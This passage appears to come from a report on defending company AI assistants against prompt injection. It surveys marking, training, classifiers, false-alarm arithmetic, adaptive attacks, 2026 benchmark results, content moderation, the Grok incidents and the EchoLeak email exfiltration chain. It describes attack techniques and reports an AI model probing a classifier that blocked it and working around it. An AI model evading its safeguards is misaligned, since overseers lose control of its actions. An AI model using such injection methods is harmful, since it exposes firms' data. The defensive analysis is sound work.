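Developers can instead include the outside text in the prompt and tell the model which part it is. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov et al., 2025) describes several ways to do this. The simplest is to put delimiters or tags around the text. Another is to add a reminder of the main task. In one version, called sandwiching, the application repeats the user's request after the outside text.

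Spotlighting, which dates from 2024, combines instructions with stronger marks. It can put delimiters at the edges of the document, insert a special character throughout so that every line is marked, or encode the whole document in a form that the model can decode but that doesn't look like an ordinary instruction. Encoding uses extra tokens, and a model that decodes poorly will also summarise poorly.

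All of these methods assume that the marks will affect which instructions the model follows. Ye and colleagues' experiments give good reason to doubt this, since the style of a passage outweighed its role tags inside the models they studied. Neelou and colleagues add that compliance varies between versions of a model, so a firm can lose some protection when its supplier updates the model. Marking is still worth doing because it takes little effort and can be used with a rented model. It was also one of the two measures that helped in Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz's small test with fixed attacks.

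The A2AS framework adds a cryptographic fingerprint to each input, which can show that nobody altered the text after the application received it. This helps against tampering inside the system, but not against a supplier's email that was already hostile when it arrived.

### Training a model to rank its sources

Developers also try to train models to act on the marks that separate instructions from other text. In the instruction hierarchy method, they assign priority levels to system instructions, user requests and outside text, then train the model on examples in which these conflict. StruQ puts the request and the data in separate fields with reserved markers, removes any imitation of those markers from the data, and trains the model to follow only the request. SecAlign uses a mixture of hostile and harmless prompts. It trains the model to prefer a response that follows the user over one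 that follows the injected text.

Training a model to resist attacks relies on future attacks being similar enough to those in training for the model to resist them too. Unlike most filters, this training adds no delay when the model is running. However, Neelou and colleagues point out that it is expensive and that developers must repeat it as attacks change. A firm that rents its model from a supplier usually can't do this training itself, so it has to rely on the supplier's training and tests.

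### Screening prompts for injection

An injection classifier is a separate model that reads text before the main model acts on it and estimates how likely the text is to contain a hostile instruction. It differs from a classifier for harmful content such as threats. Most injection classifiers learn from labelled examples of hostile and ordinary text, but some methods test how a document affects a model. In known-answer detection, a small LLM is told to repeat a code word after reading the document. If it doesn't, it probably followed an instruction in the document instead. MELON runs the agent again without the user's request. If the agent still makes the same tool call, the document probably caused it.

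Business mail is difficult for classifiers that judge only the text, because it is full of legitimate instructions. For example, a supplier may ask the buyer to confirm a date and copy in the warehouse. The classifier has to determine whether the request is addressed to a person or a machine, and whether the employee would want the assistant to act on it, but the wording may not be enough to tell.

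An attacker who has a copy of the classifier can also search for its blind spots. Anthropic recorded an intermediate version of Claude Opus 5 doing this during internal use, after a classifier that checked code changes wrongly blocked it. The model ran the classifier locally, split up its own input to find what had triggered the block, and worked around it. Someone writing a hostile email could do the same with any filter sold to the public.

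According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a detector that scores ten per cent better on a fixed benchmark is typically no harder for an adaptive attacker to evade. The paper proposes combining detectors that rely on unrelated signals, so that an attacker has to get past all of them with the same text. This should make attacks harder, but each extra detector adds false alarms.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

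Suppose the company assistant reads 1,000,000 documents in a year, 10 of them hostile, and a classifier catches 99 per cent of the hostile documents but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. On average, it flags 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 hostile documents and 999,990 × 0.01 = 9,999.9 harmless ones.

| | Hostile | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | about 10 | about 10,000 | about 10,010 |
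| Passed | about 0.1 | about 989,990 | about 989,990 |

About one alert in a thousand is genuine, even though the classifier is right 99 per cent of the time. If the firm blocks everything it flags, it stops almost every attack but also blocks 10,000 ordinary documents. A purchasing department that missed one order in every hundred because of the filter would soon have it switched off.

Human review avoids these losses but is slow. At two minutes per alert, 10,010 alerts take about 334 hours, or more than eight working weeks. The reviewer would open about a thousand harmless documents for every hostile one. People who see that many false alarms tend to start approving documents without reading them, so the reviewer might miss the ten hostile ones.

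For half the alerts to be genuine, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless document in 100,000, a thousandth of the rate in the example. A firm may find it easier to screen a smaller group of documents. If all ten hostile documents came from first-time senders, and those senders supplied 10,000 documents, the same classifier would raise about 100 false alarms and 10 true ones, which a reviewer could handle. But an attacker who took over a regular supplier's mailbox would avoid the check completely.

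Combining classifiers can also increase false alarms. If any one of seven independent classifiers could raise the alarm, and each had a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, together they would flag 1 − 0.99⁷ = 6.8 per cent of harmless documents, or about 68,000 in a million. Requiring all seven to agree would nearly eliminate false alarms, but an attacker would then have to fool only one.

The firm can also respond to an alert with a milder step than blocking, such as asking the employee to confirm before the assistant sends anything. This makes false alarms less disruptive, so the firm can tolerate more of them.

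The 99 per cent in the example is also probably too high if it comes from a fixed set of attacks, because an adaptive attacker would lower the catch rate without reducing the number of false alarms from harmless mail. To choose a filter, a firm needs to know the catch rate and the false-alarm rate on its own mail. Anthropic publishes how many attacks get past the injection probes in its products, but the published tables don't show how often the probes flag harmless text.

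### Cleaning the output

The last prompt-level control checks the model's reply, which can cause harm through links and code as well as words. For example, a misled model can put part of a contract into the web address of an image. If the chat window loads the image automatically, the request sends the text to the attacker's server without the employee clicking anything. The application can prevent this, without detecting whether anyone misled the model, by removing links to unapproved sites and displaying code as plain text.

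Output cleaning works only when the harm depends on something the cleaner recognises. It can't detect a false summary or stop data going to a site that the firm has approved. It also has to cover every output channel. If the application cleans the chat window but not outgoing mail, the assistant can still send the contract as an attachment.

The strongest result for output checks comes from a test of protecting planted secrets, which is a narrower job than cleaning links. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an LLM-based attacker revised its attacks over hundreds of rounds, making more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence set-ups. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. A filter in the application's code, which checked each response before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. With only their default safety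 settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each leaked all three secrets, the first two within ten rounds.

This is good evidence for putting the check outside the model, since the attacker could adapt and still failed. But planted secrets are easy to filter because the developers know exactly what to block. The company assistant handles contracts and prices that it is supposed to discuss with some people but not others. A filter would have to check who is entitled to what, and recognize a paraphrase of a contract that may not share a sentence with the original.

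### When attackers adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports adaptive attacks that bypassed StruQ and eleven other defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the originally reported success rates were near zero for the majority. Earlier that year, *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Zhan and colleagues) reported bypassing eight defences against indirect injection, with success rates above 50 per cent. The low attack success rates published with spotlighting, StruQ and similar methods in 2024 therefore mostly show that those methods stopped the attacks of the time.

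A later paper, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), extends the comparison to agents. It tests seven defences, including spotlighting, sandwiching, MELON, three detectors and a version of SecAlign. For each defence, it compares the strongest fixed attack with the strongest adaptive one. The adaptive attacker saw only the outcome of each attempt. The paper concludes that a defence that does well on a static benchmark can fail once an attacker optimises against it, because the benchmark measures only whether the defence recognises known injections. The main comparison uses Qwen3-4B, a small model, so the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks may differ in larger models.

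Researchers have responded in two ways. *RAISED* (2026), which trains a model on its own outputs, claims robustness only against static attacks and treats adaptive attacks as a separate question. It also describes an attempt to test adaptive attacks with PISmith, a tool that improves injections by trial and error. Against most combinations of model and defence, every attempt scored zero, so PISmith had no way to identify promising attacks and improve on them. The paper does not count this as a success, on the grounds that a failed search is not evidence of robustness. This is right, because a weak attacker would produce the same zeros as a strong defence.

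*CoER* (2026) builds the adaptive attacker into training, so that an attacking model and a defending model improve against each other. The team then froze the defender, kept training the attacker, and tested successive versions of the attacker on 1,187 held-out cases. The best version succeeded in seven of them, or 0.59 per cent.

That is a much more demanding test than a list of old attacks, but it has two weaknesses. The attacker came from the same training run as the defender, so the result is less informative about attackers who start from a completely different idea. An attacker that wins so rarely may also get too little feedback to improve, a problem *RAISED* encountered. The evidence would be more convincing if an outside team with its own methods and a large budget failed to break the same defender.

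Anthropic calls its own adaptive tests deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the exact system they face and risk detection each time they try. That gives a firm some reason to discount the results of such tests if its system has an unusual, private configuration. A firm with a typical company assistant has less reason to do so, because an attacker can rent the same model, buy the same filter and practise on them without leaving failed attempts in the firm's logs. The firm may see only the final version of the email, after the attacker has found wording that works. *Beyond Pattern Matching* argues that the defences that last tend to rely on things an attacker can't easily change, such as where a piece of text came from. Designs that restrict the flow of data outside the model are based on the same idea.

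### What developers reported in 2026

The results in developers' system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models, improved sharply during 2026. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan had built with the UK and US government AI institutes and several developers. Participants in a competition wrote attacks for 28 scenarios, such as stealing data or making unauthorised payments. Anthropic kept 1,130 attacks that had worked well across different models.

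A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time. The rates were 0.5 and 5.5 per cent for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 3.1 and 20.0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If each of the 15 attempts on Sol had been an independent 3.1 per cent chance, the attacker would have succeeded about 38 per cent of the time. The lower measured rate suggests that attacks succeeded repeatedly in some scenarios and almost never in others.

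These attacks existed before the test began, so Anthropic also ran tests with attackers that could adapt to some extent. The table gives the results with extended thinking, a setting that has the model reason at length before it acts.

| Where the model worked | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 without safeguards | Opus 5 without safeguards | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% of attempts; 23 of 40 scenarios | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
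| Controlling a computer's screen | 200 | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
| Web browser | 10 | 31.5%; 81 of 129 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |

In the coding and screen tests, the safeguards were injection probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. Their benefit was uneven. They cut successful coding attacks on Opus 5 by about two-thirds. When Opus 5 controlled a screen without extended thinking, however, the attack success rate rose from 0.39 to 0.43 per cent with the probes on. That is one more successful attack in 2,800 attempts, which Anthropic treats as noise. For Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, the probes raised the number of coding scenarios with a successful attack from 8 to 11. This increase may also be chance, but it does not show that the probes helped.

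Anthropic tested the new models with the coding attacker, which had learned its methods on an earlier set of models. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the attacker not having learned on Opus 5.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its headline on the zero in the last row. The zero is impressive, but 129 scenarios are too few to support that claim. Even if attackers could break 2.3 per cent of such scenarios, a random sample of 129 would contain no successes about one time in twenty. The safeguards in the browser test also included a second classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so the result is partly due to a control on actions rather than prompts. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 11 of the scenarios.

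The same tests show that a model can be robust in one setting and weak in another, so a firm that wants a browsing assistant learns very little from a model's score on coding attacks. When Mythos 5 ran without safeguards, 0.45 per cent of coding attacks succeeded, compared with 29.7 per cent of browser attacks.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, reports that Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of indirect attacks in the company's internal tests, up from 96.23 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It resisted 99.99 per cent of direct injection attacks. OpenAI generates these attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses to train its models.

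The measured improvement depends heavily on the test. On the internal indirect tests, the share of successful attacks fell from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent, about an eighteenth of its former level. On a set of 1,810 Gray Swan attacks, the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0 per cent for Sol to 8.5 per cent for Astra, about a third of the earlier rate. One likely reason is that the internal tests resemble Astra's training more closely. The Gray Swan result is probably a better guide to how Astra would handle attacks from people outside OpenAI.

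The published figures, 8.5 per cent for Astra and 2.0 per cent for Opus 5, don't show how the two models would compare on the same test. OpenAI used a larger Gray Swan set, with attacks from a later round of the competition. Sol, which appears in both companies' results, scored 20.0 per cent on Anthropic's set and 27.0 per cent on OpenAI's, so the sets are not equally hard. Anthropic also tested its own models without additional safeguards, while OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards on. These differences could affect the comparison in opposite directions.

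The ranking of models can reverse from one test to another. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports internal tests of indirect prompt injection on the three GPT-5.6 models. Luna did best, with 2.94 per cent of attacks succeeding, followed by Terra with 3.32 and Sol with 3.77. On Anthropic's Gray Swan set, Sol did best at 20.0 per cent, followed by Terra at 30.4 and Luna at 43.9.

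Results are also hard to compare over time. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that, on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark in 2025, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 33.6 per cent of cases with ten attempts and 63 per cent with 100. Anthropic has since retired the Gray Swan benchmark it used to report, and OpenAI has dropped two of its older injection tests, because recent models score near the maximum on them. Some developers publish even less. VentureBeat compared safety documents from spring 2026 and found no injection benchmark for Google's Gemini 3 models.

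The Decoder contrasts the Opus 5 results with OpenAI's December 2025 admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved. TechRepublic notes that the percentages in those results are not the probability of a breach in a working system. That probability depends on how many people attack the system, how often they can try, what the model can reach and how far one successful text can spread. Anthropic points out that a single hostile passage on a public page or in a shared document can compromise any agent that reads it.

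## Why does content moderation depend on control of the prompt?

Content moderation keeps prohibited content, such as threats or instructions for making a weapon, from reaching users. Its classifiers detect harmful content rather than prompt injection. Even with its own policy, models and staff, moderation can partly fail after someone takes control of the prompt, because some parts of it take their rules from the prompt or read too little of it.

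### From written policy to human review

Moderation begins with a written policy on what the system may produce. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) call theirs a constitution in *Constitutional Classifiers*. It lists restricted content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals, and permitted content, such as the properties of household chemicals. The permitted list helps keep the system from refusing every chemistry question.

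Suppose an employee asks the company assistant to write a threatening letter to a former colleague. An input classifier checks the request first. In Sharma and colleagues' system, the classifier receives the entire input inside a template that describes the classification task, and it can block the request before the model answers. If the request passes, the model may still refuse because of its safety training. The model processes the whole prompt, so the system prompt, the employee's files and the earlier conversation can all affect whether it refuses.

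An output classifier evaluates the reply as the model writes it. Sharma and colleagues' version uses only the reply, not the request. After each token, it estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the application cuts the reply off if the score crosses a threshold.

Human reviewers usually read only the conversations that software or users have flagged. Anthropic finds some of these through "self-assessment", which it has used since June 2026. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, Claude assesses the conversation right after replying, in a short note that the user doesn't see. On Claude Fable 5, this flags 78 per cent of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones. Self-assessment doesn't block the reply, so a reviewer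 would see the threatening letter only after the employee had received it.

### When the policy is itself a prompt

A provider can train a policy into a classifier or write it into the classifier's input. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a guard model whose input contains, in order, a paragraph defining safe and unsafe responses, a list of 27 categories, the user's prompt, and the model's response. The opening paragraph also covers some awkward cases. For example, it defines a reply that refuses and then complies as unsafe. Anyone who can edit such a paragraph may be able to change what the guard blocks.

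Developers can also put content rules in the main model's system prompt. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how the newspaper's reporters put 41 political questions to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, using system prompts from different dates. When they asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok replied with the prompt of 16 May 2025 that it couldn't answer without neutral statistics. With the prompt of 6 July, which told it to give politically incorrect answers, it answered the question. The reporters could change the instructions but not the model's training, so this is good evidence that a system prompt can change what a model will say.

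### Grok in May and July 2025

Grok also replies to users in public on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the bot that writes these replies. xAI called the change unauthorised and said it "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". For a few hours, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) gives the example of a reply to a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics.

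xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but the person who made this one got around it. The company said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and add checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review. It also promised a team that would watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems had missed, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* complains that xAI was far from precise about the culprit and the technical details. xAI had blamed an unauthorised change once before, in February, when users found that Grok would not name Musk in answers about who spreads misinformation.

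The July failure came from an update that xAI made to code upstream of Grok at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. In a thread quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company said the update had added deprecated instructions that altered how Grok interpreted users' posts. These instructions led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, even extremist ones, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

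The update was live for 16 hours, during which Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". Many of its posts later disappeared, as Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports, but some had already spread widely. xAI apologised, removed the deprecated code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

The old code may not have been the only cause. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI had deliberately edited the published prompt in ways that also pushed Grok towards provocative answers. PolitiFact, citing The Verge, reports that the new instructions were to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

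Publishing the prompts after the May incident did not prevent the one in July. A published prompt lets outsiders check the text a company intends to use, but other code can add to that text before the model receives it. Content from the web can also add to it. On 15 July, xAI said that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, had searched the internet and picked up a viral meme in which it called itself MechaHitler. Willison (2025) quotes the statement, in which xAI says it has adjusted the prompts again.

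Neither failure began with an outside attacker. In May, someone who could edit the prompt changed it, and in July the company's own update changed it. Users' posts certainly shaped what Grok wrote in July, and Musk said it had been "too compliant to user prompts", but xAI's apology, quoted in *Elon Musk's AI Company Apologizes Over Chatbot Grok's 'Horrific' Antisemitic Posts*, attributed their influence to the deprecated code. Preventing the May change required a control on who could edit the prompt, since screening users' posts for injection would not have stopped it.

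A later case is a better example of outside pressure. In March 2026, X investigated racist posts that Grok had written in response to users' prompts, according to the OECD's AI-generated summary, *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026). Users may not need a jailbreak to get such posts if the policy is loose enough.

A hate-speech classifier that received only Grok's replies and used its own policy would not have received the deprecated instructions, so it could have blocked many of the July posts. The May replies would have been harder to catch. A classifier whose policy allows discussion of South African politics might well pass a paragraph on the subject, and without the user's question it could not detect that the user had asked about baseball.

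### When a classifier reads only a fragment

The company assistant's model works from the whole conversation, but a classifier may read only the latest message or only the reply. An attacker can exploit this by splitting a request into several harmless-looking parts, or by having the model disguise its reply so that it makes sense only alongside the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that both methods could get past Anthropic's original pair of input and output classifiers.

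The disguise also makes the model less useful to the attacker. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2 per cent correctly, but 32.3 and 49 per cent under two attacks of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues are worried by the gap between the two attacks, because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model even less.

Their remedy is an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt, then reads the reply together with the prompt as the model writes it. This means covering more text, however, and when Google DeepMind built a comparable screen, the hardest part was moving from short inputs to long ones, according to *Exstill* (2026). A classifier for the company assistant would have to handle long contracts and email threads, where a few harmful lines are easy to miss.

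### Harmless content that nobody authorised

Even a moderation classifier that read everything perfectly would only determine whether content is harmful. Prompt control has to determine whether the person behind an instruction had the authority to give it. The company assistant can get either judgment wrong.

| | Someone with authority asked | Nobody with authority asked |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless content | The assistant sends a supplier the delivery date an employee has approved | The assistant sends a contract to a stranger because an email told it to |
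| Harmful content | The assistant writes a threatening letter for an employee | The assistant sends threats to customers because an email told it to |

Moderation can catch both cases in the bottom row, but it has no basis for treating the two in the top row differently. A message with a signed contract attached might match word for word what an employee would send to the firm's lawyer. A better harm classifier wouldn't help, because the problem is who asked for the message and who receives it.

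If the firm gave the classifier the recipient's name and a list of who may see which contract, the classifier would be estimating a permission that ordinary software could look up. AWS's *Enterprise-grade security and governance for generative AI applications* lists access controls separately from output moderation and recommends both, with human review for high-risk cases. Permissions can't replace moderation, because an employee with every permission can still ask for the threatening letter.

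### Can moderation hold when the prompt does not?

Anthropic designed its Constitutional Classifiers to block harmful answers even when a jailbreak gets past the model's own refusals. Its researchers used a written policy, the constitution, to generate harmful and harmless requests and replies, then translated, paraphrased or disguised them in the style of known jailbreaks. They trained the classifiers on these examples, so editing the assistant's system prompt would not change the policy the classifiers apply.

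They first tested a prototype on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten such questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody found a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype also refused about 44 per cent of Claude.ai traffic, so it was far too strict for ordinary use.

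Sharma and colleagues then measured what each part contributed, using a sample of the participants' prompts. About 16 per cent succeeded against a model with no safety training, and 14 per cent against one trained to refuse. Adding the input classifier reduced the rate to 2 per cent, and adding the output classifier reduced it further to 0.5 per cent. The starting rate was low, probably because participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get them past the classifiers. Even so, most of the reduction came from the classifiers, which were separate from the model the participants were trying to mislead.

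A later, more practical version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent in a test. The refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and the system needed 23.7 per cent more computation.

Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the system withstood attacks for five days, but by the end of the week four of the 339 participants had got answers to all eight questions. One of them used a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across most questions in a subject. The demonstration was easier to attack than a real service because participants got quick feedback from an automatic grader and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

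#### The successor

Cunningham and colleagues published the successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, in January 2026. It starts with a linear probe, a very small classifier that uses the internal activations the model produces while answering. The model has already computed these, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe has to score replies before they are complete, and one odd word could trigger a false alarm, so its training averages the scores over 16 tokens.

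If the probe's score crosses a threshold, a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose an attacker found wording that lowered the classifier's score from 3 to −1 while the probe's stayed at 2. The final score would fall by 1.8, from 2.45 to 0.65, whereas the classifier's own score would fall by 4. In a month of real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the second stage. The probe can be oversensitive because the system doesn't refuse an exchange just for reaching that stage. But an attack that the probe misses never reaches the stronger classifier.

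The table compares the designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
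| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Exchange classifiers in two stages | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The final design saves computing. Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1 per cent to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.0.

The evidence of greater robustness is weaker because testers found few vulnerabilities. At the rate observed for separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would have produced 13 × 198/695 = 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. If discoveries came at random, testers would still have found one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The designs also guarded different models, and the questions and rewards changed between tests. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final design in an estimated 1,736 hours, but experts outside the reward programme found some for the two-stage design.

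False refusals fell by less than Anthropic's summary suggests. The summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports a drop of 87 per cent, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. However, the 0.38 was the increase over an unguarded model in the 2025 sample, and Cunningham and colleagues' own figure for separate classifiers is 0.073 per cent. From that baseline, refusals fell by about a third, and the two intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one.

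Later in 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026) reported universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers, and Amazon researchers got past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.

Anthropic responded to the Amazon finding with a new classifier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports the company's statement that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Fable 5's filters had been strict since its launch in June. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered them.

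A flagged request to Fable 5 goes to a less capable model, so a false alarm disrupts the user less than a refusal would. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that reduced these switches by about 85 per cent for biology questions in the company's tests. The safeguards on Fable 5.1, released in September, raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because of the model's greater cyber capabilities. The 0.05 per cent in Cunningham and colleagues' test is therefore a poor guide to how often a more dangerous model's safeguards will interfere with users' requests.

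### Which checks are independent of the prompt?

A check is more independent if its rules come from outside the assistant's prompt and a different model or a person applies them.

| Check | Where its rules come from | What happens if someone takes control of the assistant's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Content rules in the system prompt | The prompt itself | The rules can change or lose their effect |
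| The model's refusals and self-assessment | Mostly training | The misled model is still the one applying them |
| Separate classifier with a written policy in its input | A second prompt | The policy stays the same if different people control that prompt |
| Separate classifier with a trained policy | Training | The policy stays the same, though the attacker's text may still fool the classifier |
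| Human review | The written policy | Reviewers can still recognise harm, but only in what reaches them |

The classifiers in the table are only partly independent, because they must read text the attacker has influenced. A probe reads the activations of the model under attack, and the prompt shapes those too. Anthropic argues that these activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than the model's final output. The application must also act on what a classifier finds. In the 2025 prototype test, a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply.

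The strongest results also come from a narrow task. Sharma and colleagues tested a chatbot on preset questions about weapons and did not cover other uses. If an attacker took over the company assistant through an email, a classifier like theirs could still stop it from explaining how to make a nerve agent, but not from sending a contract to a competitor.

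## How can a misled model defeat data governance?

Data governance is the set of rules and controls for who may use which data, for what purpose and for how long. It might stop a misled assistant from sending a contract to a competitor even when content moderation doesn't. Most firms had some version of it long before they bought an AI assistant, and it usually assumes that whoever may open a file also decides what happens to its contents. When an assistant opens the file, an outsider's text can influence that decision.

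### What each control checks, and when

| Control | What it checks | When | Why a misled assistant can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access rights | Whether an account may open a file | When the assistant searches for the file or opens it | The assistant uses the employee's account, so the check succeeds |
| Sensitivity label | Nothing by itself; it marks a file as, say, "Confidential" so that other software can apply a rule | A person or program sets it on the file, and other software reads it later | New text that the assistant writes may have no label |
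| Data loss prevention (DLP) | Whether content has a restricted label or matches a pattern, such as a card number | Usually when content leaves through a channel the software watches | The assistant may reword the content or use another channel |
| Purpose limit | Whether a use fits the reason the firm holds the data | Usually when someone designs or approves a system | Nobody checks the purpose again each time the assistant reads a file |
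| Retention rule | Whether data has reached its deletion date | On a schedule | Anything not yet deleted is available, including copies in old chats |

Only the purpose limit distinguishes an employee's request from an attacker's, and software rarely checks it. A firm can enforce some purpose limits in software, for example by keeping job applications in a store that only the recruitment system can open. But a file system has no obvious way to enforce a rule such as "use this contract only to answer the supplier's question".

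*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates access control from what it calls action control. Access control governs which data a system may read, while action control governs, at the moment of action, what the system may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do. The paper acknowledges that these terms are its own, but they fit this problem well. A firm can have excellent access control but almost no action control, and it may not notice until it connects an assistant to its files.

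### Valid rights, wrong purpose

Suppose an employee in purchasing asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail, and one message contains hidden instructions to look up a rival supplier's offer. The assistant requests the offer, and the file system returns it because the employee's account has permission to read it. The log shows her account opening a purchasing document during working hours, which she does every day. Every access check worked correctly, but the assistant retrieved the file for an outsider who has no account.

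Broad permissions let a misled model expose more data. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) reports that Microsoft 365 Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see, but that security experts worry about how much that is. Before AI search, a salary file in a badly configured shared folder was fairly safe because nobody knew it was there. An assistant can find it in seconds, whether the request comes from an employee or from instructions in a stranger's email.

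Labels and DLP could still stop the rival's offer on its way out, but both can miss it once the assistant copies or rewords it. A label is attached to a file, so if the assistant copies two sentences from that file into a new email, the email doesn't automatically get the label. A DLP rule that matches patterns can recognise a bank account number or an exact passage, but a sentence such as "the other bidder is about a tenth cheaper" contains neither. This can happen without any attempt to hide the offer, because people often use the assistant to reword text.

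### EchoLeak

In 2025, researchers demonstrated this gap in a widely used product, Microsoft 365 Copilot. A vulnerability called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) let an outsider take internal data by sending an email. Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, found it, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and described it in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025).

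The attacker did not need access to Copilot, which was open only to the organisation's employees, and could send the email from any address. The email stayed in the employee's mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question and the retrieval system selected part of the email as relevant. Aim Labs made this more likely by covering many everyday office topics in the email. The prompt then contained the attacker's instructions alongside the employee's question and the internal material Copilot had retrieved.

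That material could come from the employee's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats. The attack could take whatever was in the model's context at that moment, including the earlier conversation. It could not simply copy the whole mailbox, but the email told Copilot to pick the most sensitive item available.

Four safeguards failed on the way:

1. Microsoft's injection classifier was supposed to stop hostile text before the model read it. The email looked like ordinary instructions to its human recipient, so the classifier passed it.
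2. Copilot removed outside links from its answers but did not recognise every format in which a link can appear. The attack used this gap to put the stolen data into the address of an image.
3. The browser loaded images automatically but only from approved sites. One approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch an outside address on request, so the data left through Microsoft's own infrastructure.
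4. Copilot normally cites the sources of an answer. The email got it to leave itself out, so the employee had no clue that an outside message was involved.

None of these four was an access check. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) classifies the retrieval step partly as broken access control, which is debatable because the employee was entitled to open both the email and the internal files. Copilot lacked a rule about combining them. Ravia's term for the problem, "LLM scope violation", is more precise. It means that instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent.

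#### How serious was it?

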